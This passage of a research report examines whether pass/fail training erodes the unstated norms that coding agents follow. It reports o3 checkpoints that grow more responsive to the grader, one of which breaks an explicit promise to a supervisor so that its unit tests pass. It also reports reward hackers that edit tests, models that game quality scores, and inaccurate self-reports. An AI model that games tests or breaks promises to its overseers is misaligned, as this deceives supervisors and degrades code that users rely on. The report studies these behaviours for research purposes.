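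Log odds make it easier to compare features with different starting rates. A model that already writes comprehensions most of the time has little room to write more. A rise from 86% to 96% is only ten percentage points, but it multiplies the odds by about four, so it gives nearly the same gap in log odds as a rise from 50% to 80%.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, users and the leadership. On short Python problems, the gaps correctly showed which party each version had learned to please. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model had. The method therefore detected the direction of the change, but its absolute scores may be less reliable.

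### How the gap changed while o3 trained

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement-learning run for o3, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities, and the checkpoints had no safety training. It took 36 trained copies of each checkpoint to cover every feature, pair of parties and direction. These copies then wrote code in 14 evaluations.

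Averaged over the evaluations and features, the gap in favour of the grader trended upward against users, the leadership and EU law. The gaps among those three stayed flat or changed comparatively little. Late checkpoints had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular, not to every party the documents described.

The strength of the evidence varied considerably between evaluations. The table gives the estimated probability that the grader's gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first:

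| Evaluation | Against users | Against OpenAI's leadership | Against EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short Python problems | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Coding task that requires breaking a promise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Coding task with an ethical dilemma | 0.171 | 0.886 | 1.000 |
| Programming exercises with tools | 0.658 | 0.806 | 0.598 |
| Average of all 14 evaluations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

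The exercises with tools most resemble a coding agent's ordinary work, and they give only weak evidence of a rise. The other ten of the 14 evaluations place a small piece of Python inside a dilemma, such as whether to falsify a safety report. Højmark and colleagues added them because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading. The average therefore reflects unusual situations more than routine programming.

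The probabilities also account only for chance variation in the programs each copy wrote. The researchers trained each copy once, so they can't fully separate the trend from differences between training runs. When they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the results fell within six percentage points of one another, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. The results would probably have varied more with independent sets.

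Better recall of the documents could explain part of the trend. Every checkpoint recalled the grader's preference almost perfectly when the researchers asked directly, but later checkpoints mentioned the documents' claims more often while writing code. The share that did so rose from about 1% to 11% among the attempts with the longest reasoning on the ten dilemma tasks. The gap still appeared to grow when the researchers kept only attempts that recalled the preferences correctly, but very few attempts from the first checkpoint met that condition.

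The models' reasoning also mentioned the grader far more than anyone else. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint's reasoning mentioned that graders reward single quotes but not that the leadership wanted double quotes, and the checkpoint used single quotes. It therefore didn't weigh the two preferences and choose the grader's. The programmer would get the same code whether the model overlooked their preference or deliberately overrode it, but a reminder might fix an oversight more easily.

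### Error handling on its own

Højmark and colleagues report the o3 trend as an average of the three features, so it isn't clear whether sensitivity on error handling rose as much as on quotation marks. They also report that, before any document training, all four checkpoints used try/except, Python's way of catching an exception, at rates about equally close to 0% or 100% on short Python problems. The default habit therefore seems to have changed little during the run. If sensitivity to the grader did rise for this feature, a count of fail-soft code before and after training would not have shown it.

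Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had used reinforcement learning to train versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing unit tests. Both versions learned to get around the tasks by changing the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these reward hackers with the original models. On short Python problems, the gap in favour of the grader was larger in both reward hackers than in the originals for all three features, including error handling.

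For comprehensions, where exact figures are available, the average difference between the two copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently judged that gpt-oss-120b adopted reward hacking more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The models had learned something broader than one trick, since the documents never mentioned changing tests.

This comparison covers models before and after training on test results. But these tasks let a model earn the reward by cheating, so the result doesn't show what training on sound tests would do. Error handling also didn't shift on every task. On the task that involves a promise, both versions of Kimi K2.5 almost never used try/except, whichever party was said to want it. They rarely mentioned the documents' claims about error handling during that task, so the documents may not have influenced them.

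### When the grader rewards breaking a promise

Choosing a quotation mark to suit a grader does no harm. Højmark and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the choice mattered. To finish a coding task, the model needed a restricted tool, and to get the necessary rights it had to promise a supervisor that it would never use the tool. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. These are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

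| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint kept its promises 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so it retained both the ability and the tendency to keep them. Its behaviour depended heavily on that belief, as one would expect of a conditional norm. A second task, which gives the model an incentive to falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

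Without any document training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task. A model rewarded throughout training for completing tasks may expect the grader to reward completion by default. The early checkpoint, though, broke its promise much less often after training on either set of documents. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made the model more honest in general, in addition to changing its beliefs about the grader.

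In one transcript, again chosen as an illustration, the late checkpoint considered both preferences and chose the grader's. It recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure, but reasoned that the grader runs unit tests, which would fail if it stopped, so it made the promise and used the tool anyway.

### What this adds to the question of inheritance

In theory, pass/fail training should leave a norm mostly unchanged if following it doesn't affect the chance of passing. But the o3 results suggest that a model may still write the same code by default while becoming more willing to change it when it believes the grader wants something else. Højmark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning encourages this because working out what the grader rewards helps on almost any task, whereas a particular shortcut helps only on some.

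The style experiments can't show that a model would give up a norm that matters to the programmer, because the three styles were chosen so that neither option is correct. The promise experiment does involve a real downside, but the model made its promise explicitly, so keeping it wasn't a tacit norm. A closer test would teach two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether the grader penalises hidden errors, then give them tasks like the shop's, in which a hidden error costs somebody money.

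The method may also work less well on other models. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that similar training made a model rate reward hacking more favourably but didn't prevent reward hacking from leading to wider misbehaviour, so a model's answers can change more than its behaviour. Højmark and colleagues searched about 80,000 responses for signs that their models doubted the implanted claims and found one, but a model could doubt a claim without saying so. They also warn that more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

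The o3 checkpoints came from one training run and were not the model that OpenAI released. Companies usually train a model further before release, partly to change how it behaves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, describes extensive training after pretraining to align the model's behaviour with a written set of values. The o3 results can't show whether such training makes a model care more about what users want or teaches it what safety graders reward.

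Evidence from released models is mixed. The original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader by 33 percentage points on comprehensions, while Kimi K2.5 favoured it by only two. The documents described OpenAI's grader, so they may have had less effect on a model from another company.

Anthropic (2026) reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that when researchers weakened the model's internal representations of being graded, it earned less reward in training environments and showed fewer of the habits that graders encourage. The effects were mostly on style and presentation, and the researchers saw no severe increase in misbehaviour. The representations were less active in ordinary use than in training, so a habit that depends on them may be weaker in the code that users receive.

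## Can instructions or richer rewards restore the norms?

If an agent breaks a norm by default, what makes it follow the norm again can show what it has lost. Suppose the agent that returns a price of 0 when the database fails lets the error through once it is told "Do not hide errors". The instruction names the norm without explaining how to apply it, so the model must already have known how and just didn't do it by default. If the instruction doesn't help, some of the agent's attempts may still be good, and a program could pick those out. If none are, developers have to retrain the model with a different reward or new examples.

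If an instruction supplies the knowledge itself, as a rule to raise `PriceUnavailable` would, a model's success in following it is weaker evidence that the model already had that knowledge. Success also can't show that pass/fail training removed a default of following the norm, since the starting model may never have had that default. Still, one added clause cut over-editing by about a third in Zhu, Lim and Kan's experiment, and one added sentence made most of the models that Wu and colleagues tested write much more secure code. The models evidently still have much of the knowledge they need to avoid over-editing and write secure code.

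### What projects write in instruction files

Developers can make such reminders permanent by putting them in an instruction file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents load at the start of a session. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, found at least one of these files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub projects, and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular.

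Nearly all the files contain rules. About three-quarters have rules on code conventions and quality, and half tell the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Of the files with rules on writing tests, 4.9% forbid weakening a test to make it pass, a rule few projects would need to give a human contributor.

However, 74% of the instructions give no reason. An agent that reads "never catch exceptions" can't tell whether the rule applies even when the error is only a missing thumbnail. Instruction files therefore often lack the same information as published code, which seldom shows why programmers did what they did.

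### Whether agents follow the files

The best-known studies of these files measured whether they help agents pass tests. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on 138 tasks from 12 projects. Files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs of Claude Code and Codex, but the study had at most 17 tasks per agent and could have missed a moderate effect.

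These results are weak evidence about tacit norms, because a changelog entry or a smaller change doesn't make a test pass. The agents' behaviour is better evidence. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, agents used the package manager uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. One project in Khatri's study warned that its full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per attempt with the file, compared with 3.7 times without it.

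Agents can also follow instruction files too closely. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an instruction file in about 90% of choices, although it was out of date with the project's code.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) measured compliance in everyday use by running scripts that check individual rules on 6,541 agent commits from 268 projects. Agents followed the rules more often than not, but they followed some consistently and others never. These compliance rates don't measure how much the instruction files helped, since an agent may obey a rule that matches what it would have done anyway.

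Whether agents follow a rule seems to depend on what it requires. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects' policies about AI contributions. Agents sometimes followed rules that add a step, such as disclosing that an AI wrote the code. Without help, they never followed rules that require them to refuse the task or hand it over, partly because they opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. But according to *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), putting the exact text in the prompt did not make agents refuse either. Training that rewards only finished tasks could produce this pattern, because an agent that declines a task earns nothing. However, the study did not compare models before and after such training.

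When a written rule isn't enough, developers can sometimes turn it into an automatic check. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a tool, ContextCov, that does this and achieved 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules appeared only in the prompt. This works for rules that a program can check, and the tests then no longer omit those rules.

### Following explicit constraints

*ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of how well agents follow stated norms. It takes 358 tasks from real projects and adds 2,836 constraints of the kind developers give agents. For example, an agent might have to edit only one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it, and add a test before reporting that it has finished. Rules and a language model then check the final code and the record of what the agent did.

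Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the ten models, meeting 70.1% of the individual constraints, but it met every requirement on only 19.0% of tasks. An average task has 9.6 items to check, including those on the order or priority of constraints, and the model passed 69% of all items. If its failures were independent, it would pass every item on only about 3% of average-length tasks, so the failures must cluster in certain tasks. The all-or-nothing score is somewhat harsh, because a task still counts as a failure when two constraints conflict and the agent rightly sacrifices the less important one.

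Compliance differed by kind of constraint. These are averages over seven models, each running in two agent programs:

| Kind of constraint | Share met |
|---|---|
| Dependencies and build | 72.4% |
| Scope and size of the change | 66.6% |
| Testing | 56.6% |
| Order of work and conduct | 50.1% |
| Reporting what was done | 41.0% |

An agent can stay within scope by leaving other files alone. To report its work accurately, it has to keep track of what it did throughout the task and claim no more than that.

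Adding the constraints changed the test pass rate by only +0.7 percentage points on average, so partial compliance did little to hurt agents' test results. Zhu, Lei and colleagues classified the failures and most often attributed them to the agent missing a constraint or giving it low priority. Compliance also depended on the program running the model. GPT-5.4-Mini met 60% of the constraints in one agent program and 32% in another, so a failure to follow an instruction doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability.

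*ANCHOR* can't show how far instructions restored the norms, because it reports compliance only for runs that included the instructions. An agent that meets two-thirds of the scope limits when told about them might have met half without being told.

### Asking for quality in general

A vague request for better code may not improve it. Kadam took ordinary programming prompts, added an instruction to aim for quality, and gave each of four models one attempt per task. A static analyser, a program that looks for faults in code without running it, found more maintainability issues in every model's code. The count rose by 4 to 7 per 1,000 lines, from a baseline of 21 to 29. The programs were also 9% to 14% longer. Complexity and a language model's ratings of readability hardly changed.

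This result does not necessarily contradict the success of the short reminders about edits and security. All of Kadam's prompts, including those without the added instruction, already contained the benchmark's own request for a quality such as readability, so the experiment tested the effect of a second reminder. The successful reminders were also more specific. "Keep as much of the original code as possible" rules out many edits, whereas a model can respond to a request for quality by adding checks and comments.

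### Rewarding similarity to the human patch

Instructions have to work anew in every session, whereas a different reward could change the default. One option is to reward a model for writing what the developer wrote. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters this way on bug reports from GitHub and the patches that fixed them. An answer in the wrong format earned −1. Any other answer earned a score between 0 and 1 for how closely its text matched the developer's patch:

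```
similarity = 2 × matching characters / total characters in both patches
```

Suppose the developer's patch for the shop has 60 characters. An identical patch scores 1. A 600-character rewrite that contains those 60 characters scores 120/660, or about 0.18. This reward can therefore give different scores to patches that score the same under a pass/fail reward, and it favours the developer's size and style without anyone stating those norms.

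The reward can also score a wrong patch above a right one. If a model copies the 60 characters but writes `<` where the developer wrote `<=`, it scores 118/119, or 0.99, and the program may still be broken. A correct fix that takes another approach could score much lower. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may discourage such alternatives. They report only whether the trained model's patches passed the tests, so we don't know whether the patches became smaller or easier to review.

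Later work suggests that similarity is an unreliable substitute for running the code. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four models of seven or eight billion parameters with different rewards. Rewarding similarity raised some test scores and lowered others. One model's success rate on recent contest problems fell from 13.4% to 7.1%. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) recommend using test results as the main reward whenever tests are available, and similarity only as a supplement.

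### Rewarding what an analyser or another model approves

A static analyser can supply a reward using fewer resources than tests. In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, rewarding code for passing static checks improved results overall for three of the four models, and for some models it cut training time by up to half. But the researchers, too, measured only test results.

Kadam came closer to measuring the norms by training two Gemma 4 models with a reward for code that passed tests and had no analyser findings. He compared them with the untrained versions, giving every model four attempts and keeping the best. Maintainability issues fell from 19.2 to 12.9 per 1,000 lines for one model and from 20.7 to 14.0 for the other. On measures that don't use the analyser, such as complexity and security tests, the trained models were clearly better in only one of eight comparisons. Human raters saw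 no clear difference either, so the models had mostly learned to satisfy the analyser.

A reward can also come from a language model that judges the code. Developers may train the judge on people's preferences or give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. For the shop, the criteria could be that a database failure reaches the caller and that the patch changes only what it needs to. A rubric can cover norms that are hard to test, but only those that somebody remembered to write down.

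Judges vary in reliability. Kadam cites a study in which a model's readability ratings had a correlation of just 0.02 with people's. His own judge, which used a rubric and corrected for length, had a correlation of 0.72 with the average of two human raters. That is good enough to compare large groups of programs, but training a model on the judge's scores would push it towards the judge's errors. A model that has learned to seek reward may also follow the rubric because the grader uses it, and drop a norm when it expects a different grader.

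### How models game a quality score

Kadam describes an experiment in which a model rewarded only for quality learned to produce empty programs or comments. Writing no code avoids faults such as insecure calls and complicated functions. In another study he cites, effectively empty output got a perfect maintainability score.

Less extreme gaming is harder to notice. The shop patch that returns 0 catches only `DatabaseError`, so it would pass an analyser that flags only catch-all exception handlers. In a user study that Kadam cites, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed a widely used analyser. Another re-evaluation found that analysers overestimated the security of generated code by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the "secure" programs didn't work.

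The usual remedy is to count the quality score only if the code passes its tests. Masud and colleagues describe a method that applies this rule to a model's judgement of reasoning, so that good reasoning can't compensate for a wrong program. This rules out empty code, but a model can game the tests too. Kadam reports that GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks in a benchmark designed to catch models that write code for particular tests. A program can therefore be useless even if it passes its tests and satisfies an analyser. Developers need at least one measure not used in training to find out whether the code has improved.

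### What companies say they reward

Like Cursor, OpenAI has trained for more than passing tests. When it released codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent, in 2025, it said it had trained the model to produce code that closely matches human style and preferences for pull requests. The prompt it recommends for the later GPT-5.3-Codex still spells out several norms.

A commercial agent may over-edit because its developers rewarded small edits too weakly, or because they rewarded some other preference that favours long code. An agent that edits sparingly may have learned to do so from a style reward rather than kept the habit from pretraining.

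### Choosing the best of several attempts

Developers can also leave the model unchanged, ask it for several solutions and keep the best one. Kadam used a simple version of this method as a baseline, discarding attempts that failed the examples given in the task and ranking the rest by how few problems static analysers found. With four attempts, maintainability issues in Claude Opus 5.5's code fell from 21.4 to 15.3 per 1,000 lines.

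Many published techniques for improving code quality call the model several times, so their benefit may come from the extra attempts. To check, Kadam tested 66 techniques on Gemma 4 31B, including special prompts, teams of agents, repair loops and further training. Compared with a single attempt, 51 improved the quality they targeted. Compared with the best of about four attempts, one was clearly better on its main target, 22 were clearly worse, and 43 showed no clear difference. Chance alone would produce about two apparent wins in 66 comparisons at the usual 95% level, so the one success may not be real.

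The baseline has an advantage on readability, because the analyser that provides the main readability score also helps rank the attempts. It has no such advantage on efficiency or security. The comparison covers only one model, and small benefits could be hidden among the 43 close results. Still, the comparison is strong evidence that beating a single attempt isn't enough to show that a technique itself helped.

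Choosing among several attempts can reduce correctness. For both Gemma models, taking more samples lowered the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests on an older benchmark. The ranking uses only a few example tests, so a tidy but wrong program can rank above a correct one.

More fundamentally, this method can only find solutions that the model still writes. If a share *p* of its attempts pass the tests and follow the norm, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts include at least one such solution is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

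| Attempts that pass and follow the norm | At least one in 4 | At least one in 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 97% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

More attempts can often recover good solutions that training has only made less common, provided the ranking places them above worse ones. Even a perfect ranking would rarely help if training has nearly eliminated good solutions, because there would seldom be one to select. Ke and colleagues' larger model came close to this on circuit code, where even ten attempts seldom included a minimal repair after pass/fail training.

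Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it reinforces what the model already writes. Wei and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for reproducing the developer's patch exactly and 0 for any other answer in the right format. The model almost never matched a patch exactly, so the average reward was still close to zero at the end of training. Given the right files, this version fixed 29.0% of the benchmark's bugs, compared with 34.8% for the version that earned partial credit for similarity. Partial credit helps because the model can learn from its closest attempts even if it never writes the ideal patch.

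## Do human programmers keep tacit norms when judged on one target?

Critics who blame pass/fail training for an agent's bad habits, such as writing insecure patches that pass their tests, assume that a human programmer with the same request and tests would have done better. The developers whose projects GenProg tried to repair did do better, but they knew the software and wanted it to work. In studies where programmers had a single goal, or a request that mentioned only what the program should do, they often neglected whatever nobody had mentioned.

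### Five teams with five goals

Weinberg and Schulman (1974), in *Goals and Performance in Computer Programming*, had five teams write the same program but told each team to optimise something different. They then ranked every team on all five goals, with 1 as the best:

| What the team had to optimise | Memory use | Readable output | Readable code | Few statements | Programming time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
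| Memory use | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Readable output | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Readable code | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Few statements | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2–3 |
| Programming time | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Of the five teams, four came first on their own goal and one came second. The team that had to finish quickly wrote the least readable code, although programmers generally expect code to be readable whether or not anyone asks for it.

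Some goals were compatible. The team that aimed for few statements also used little memory, and the team that aimed for readable output wrote the most readable code, ahead of the team that had aimed for it. Pursuing one target therefore does the most harm to qualities that compete with it, which is also what theory predicts for pass/fail training.

The ranking shows that programmers respond to the goal they receive, but not how much they sacrifice on other goals. If every team ranks first on its own goal, the other teams must share second to fifth place, which average 3.5, even if the programs hardly differ. Teams averaged 3.45 on the goals they weren't given. With only one team per goal, some of the differences may reflect the teams' skill.

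### Programmers who weren't asked for security

A website shouldn't store its users' passwords as plain text, because anyone who steals the database can then read them. The usual safe method is to store a hash, which is the output of a function that is very hard to reverse. When a user logs in, the site hashes the password they enter and compares the result with the stored hash. Users can register and log in with either method, so ordinary functional tests pass both.

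*Don't Blame Developers!* (Naiakshina, 2020) describes a series of experiments on whether programmers store passwords securely without a reminder. Participants had to complete the registration feature of a social network in Java. The researchers told half of them that the study was about how easy programming interfaces are to use, and told the other half to store the passwords securely.

*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2017) began the series with a study of computer science students. Every student who received no reminder submitted a program that stored passwords as plain text. In a later experiment, 14 of the 20 students who received a reminder attempted secure storage, compared with two of the 20 who did not.

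Some students said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real company. *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 43 freelancers hired through a website. The researchers told them they were working for a start-up that had recently lost a developer. The freelancers didn't know they were in a study, yet they behaved much like the students. The paper's title apparently comes from a freelancer's offer. Someone who makes that offer knows plain text is a problem but is waiting for the client to ask. The offer may also show a misunderstanding, since anyone with the key can reverse encryption, which is why programmers normally hash passwords instead.

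Finally, 36 developers employed by companies did the same task. They submitted significantly more secure programs than the students, and chose better settings for secure storage than the students or the freelancers. But the reminder significantly affected them too. No employer was going to run their code, so their advantage over the students probably came more from experience than from fear of consequences.

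The tools also mattered. Some participants used Spring, a framework with optional built-in support for secure storage. Among the students and company developers who had the reminder, those using Spring chose better settings than those who had to write everything themselves. Some participants used weak methods even with the reminder, so they lacked some of the knowledge as well as the habit.

Nobody paid these programmers per passing test, so pressure to score well can't explain the plain-text passwords. Most of them seem not to have thought about security when the request didn't mention it. A one-sentence reminder also helped most of the agents that Wu and colleagues tested. Many people omit a security measure until someone asks for it, so the same omission by an agent is, on its own, weak evidence that reinforcement learning removed a norm the model used to follow.

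### Paying for one task out of two

People who follow a norm may stop if somebody pays them for something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' scores on tests of basic skills. The bonus may make teachers work harder, but it also gives them a reason to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

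The same thing can happen to a programmer. Suppose her employer can measure her progress on getting tests to pass, but not how tidy her code is. On a fixed wage, she willingly spends four hours on each. Let x be the extra hours she spends on the tests and y the extra hours she spends on tidying, where a negative number means fewer hours than before. Suppose that changing her routine costs her the equivalent of this many dollars:

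```
cost = 10 × (x² + xy + y²)
```

The term xy makes the two tasks compete, because extra hours on one make hours on the other more tiring. Now the employer offers a bonus of b dollars for each hour's worth of progress on the tests. She chooses x and y to make b·x minus the cost as large as possible, so both derivatives must be zero:

```
for y:   10x + 20y = 0        so  y = −x/2
for x:   b − 20x − 10y = 0    so  x = b/15
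```

Each extra hour on the tests therefore takes half an hour away from tidying. Suppose also that the employer needs both kinds of work, so that the value of the code is the hours on tests multiplied by the hours on tidying:

| Bonus | Hours on tests | Hours on tidying | Value of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| $30 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| $60 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| $120 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the programmer works more in total. A larger bonus draws so much of her effort away from tidying that the code becomes less valuable, even though the employer's measure keeps improving.

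Holmstrom and Milgrom also analyse a more extreme case, in which the worker cares only about total hours, not how they are divided. Even the smallest bonus then moves all the effort to the measured task, because an hour on the other task is just as tiring and earns nothing. They prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured work, the best contract pays only a fixed wage. This may explain why home renovation contracts rarely pay extra for finishing on time, although homeowners hate delays. A homeowner can't easily measure care or helpful advice. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can check its quality, and their contracts commonly include a bonus for finishing on time.

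People under this kind of pressure sometimes cheat as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving her geography pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. A coding agent does much the same thing when it hard-codes the outputs its tests check for.

### What contracts leave unsaid

Employers nevertheless give people incomplete instructions all the time, often with good results. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract. Contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps always must be, because nobody can specify what to do in every situation. Many of the missing terms come from an external structure that includes the law, the customs of a trade and the penalties for ignoring either.

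Suppose the owner of the shop hires a contractor to correct the basket total. The contract probably doesn't say that goods must not become free when the database fails. Most contractors would know this anyway and act on it, partly because they understand the trade and partly because other people can hold them to its standards. A contractor who delivers the patch that returns 0 may have to repair it without pay, could lose future work, and might face a claim for the lost money.

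A pass/fail reward is an incomplete contract without the law and professional custom that help fill the gaps in human contracts. A model may have learned a great deal about both in pretraining, but its reward for the patch that returns 0 doesn't depend on what a court or customer would think of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore propose research into building AI that can connect an incomplete instruction with the surrounding rules, as people do.

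### A company that doubled its output

A recent study suggests that people can meet a demanding target without an obvious fall in quality. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly.

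The developers don't seem to have inflated their pull request count by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and bug fixes and new features increased faster than pull requests overall. In the week after merging a pull request written with AI, developers opened more bug fixes (up 5.3 percentage points) but also more new features (up 4.8 points), so they seem to have been busier in general rather than mainly repairing what they had just merged.

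This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is weaker evidence about tacit norms. Teams undo a change when someone notices that it causes trouble, and code that hides errors or is hard to maintain may cause none for months. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability. They also note that pull requests gained lines without touching more files, which may mean the AI tools wrote more verbose code. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work, so the study covered people working through agents, not people alone.

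The target may also have put little pressure on the developers. In the study's basic model, output rose only about 10% after the announcement, apart from the effect of using AI. Individual developers' output rose when they began using AI tools, and rose more with heavier use. An employer who paid a large bonus per pull request, or dismissed developers who fell short, might have seen different results.

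The unmeasured norm that another person should examine code carefully before it is merged did weaken. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The decline in human review doesn't seem to come from the shift of effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts when, as here, the target counts merged code and not reviews, because the typical reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments per month throughout. But the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so careful reading increased much more slowly than the code it had to cover.

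### Knowledge and the number of attempts

People and models both break norms they know, since reminders improve the work of both. A current model has probably read about more security weaknesses than a typical student. A member of the shop's staff has more local knowledge, and may remember spending a day tracing orders with a price of zero. These differences in the knowledge each can apply are separate from how hard each is pushed towards a target and who holds them responsible.

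The number of attempts does affect the strength of optimisation. Suppose one in 1,000 attempts at a programming task contains a shortcut that fools the tests. A programmer who makes 20 attempts has about a 2% chance of finding it. A model that makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 training tasks will produce it about 80 times, and the algorithm will reinforce it each time. A programmer who finds the shortcut can also decide not to use it. With a pass/fail reward, no step in the training checks whether a passing solution is acceptable in other respects.

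People need fewer attempts when they understand how the measure works. The teacher in South Carolina didn't need trial and error to learn that pupils score better if they have the answers. Weinberg and Schulman's teams also pursued their assigned goals directly. Repeated selection by tests therefore differs most from human incentives when nobody has thought of the shortcut, or when a small advantage accumulates over many rounds.

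### Review and responsibility for the result

Human programmers are also accountable to colleagues, who usually read at least some of their code and can reject it for reasons that no test covers, as the maintainers in METR's study did with many agent patches. During pass/fail training, an agent's reward depends only on the tests. A person who receives a rejection from a colleague can do better next time. The same rejection may improve an agent's current patch, but it doesn't change the underlying model unless its developers use it in training.

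A strong incentive can also be safer when the person who receives it is responsible for maintaining the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of fast-food restaurants, where a franchise owner pays the chain at most 10% of sales and keeps the rest, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically gets no bonus for sales or profit. The owner has a strong reason to sell more, but loses money if the restaurant's equipment or reputation deteriorates. A manager with the same incentive could let both deteriorate at the company's expense.

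A programmer who will answer the phone when the shop's database fails is in a similar position to the franchise owner. The students and freelancers who stored plain-text passwords weren't in that position, because they would hand over the code and leave. At the company that doubled its output, 246 developers were active both before the announcement and in April 2026, so many of them probably had to work with code they had helped to write. This may be one reason quality didn't visibly collapse, although the study didn't test it.

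Making an agent continue its own work doesn't give it the same responsibility. The agents in SlopCodeBench had to extend their own programs, but any trouble this caused didn't change the model, which started its next program with the same habits.

### Where the analogy fails

The multitask model explains why people neglect norms that take effort, but not why a coding model would abandon a norm that saves effort. A programmer with a bonus for passing tests has no reason to rewrite a whole function when changing one line is enough, because the rewrite takes longer and earns the same bonus. Yet Ke and colleagues' models made proportionally fewer minimal repairs after training on correctness alone. A better explanation is that training reinforces habits and spreads them from one task to another, even to tasks where they don't help.

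Unlike training, a bonus in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model changes what the worker chooses but not what the worker likes or finds tiring. If the employer withdraws it, the programmer goes back to four hours on each task. Training changes the AI model itself, so a habit of hiding errors can persist in ordinary use, where there is no grader. The o3 checkpoints are a partial exception because some of their choices depended on what they had learned about the grader's preferences. In that respect, they behaved more like an employee who works differently for different managers.

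Penalties don't transfer well from human programmers to agents either. Contractors know they can lose money or their reputation, and this affects how they work. When an agent writes the code, law and custom penalize the people who train it, sell it or merge its work. If the shop gives away its goods for a night, the owner bears the loss, but the model's habits stay the same unless its developers hear about the failure and train against it.
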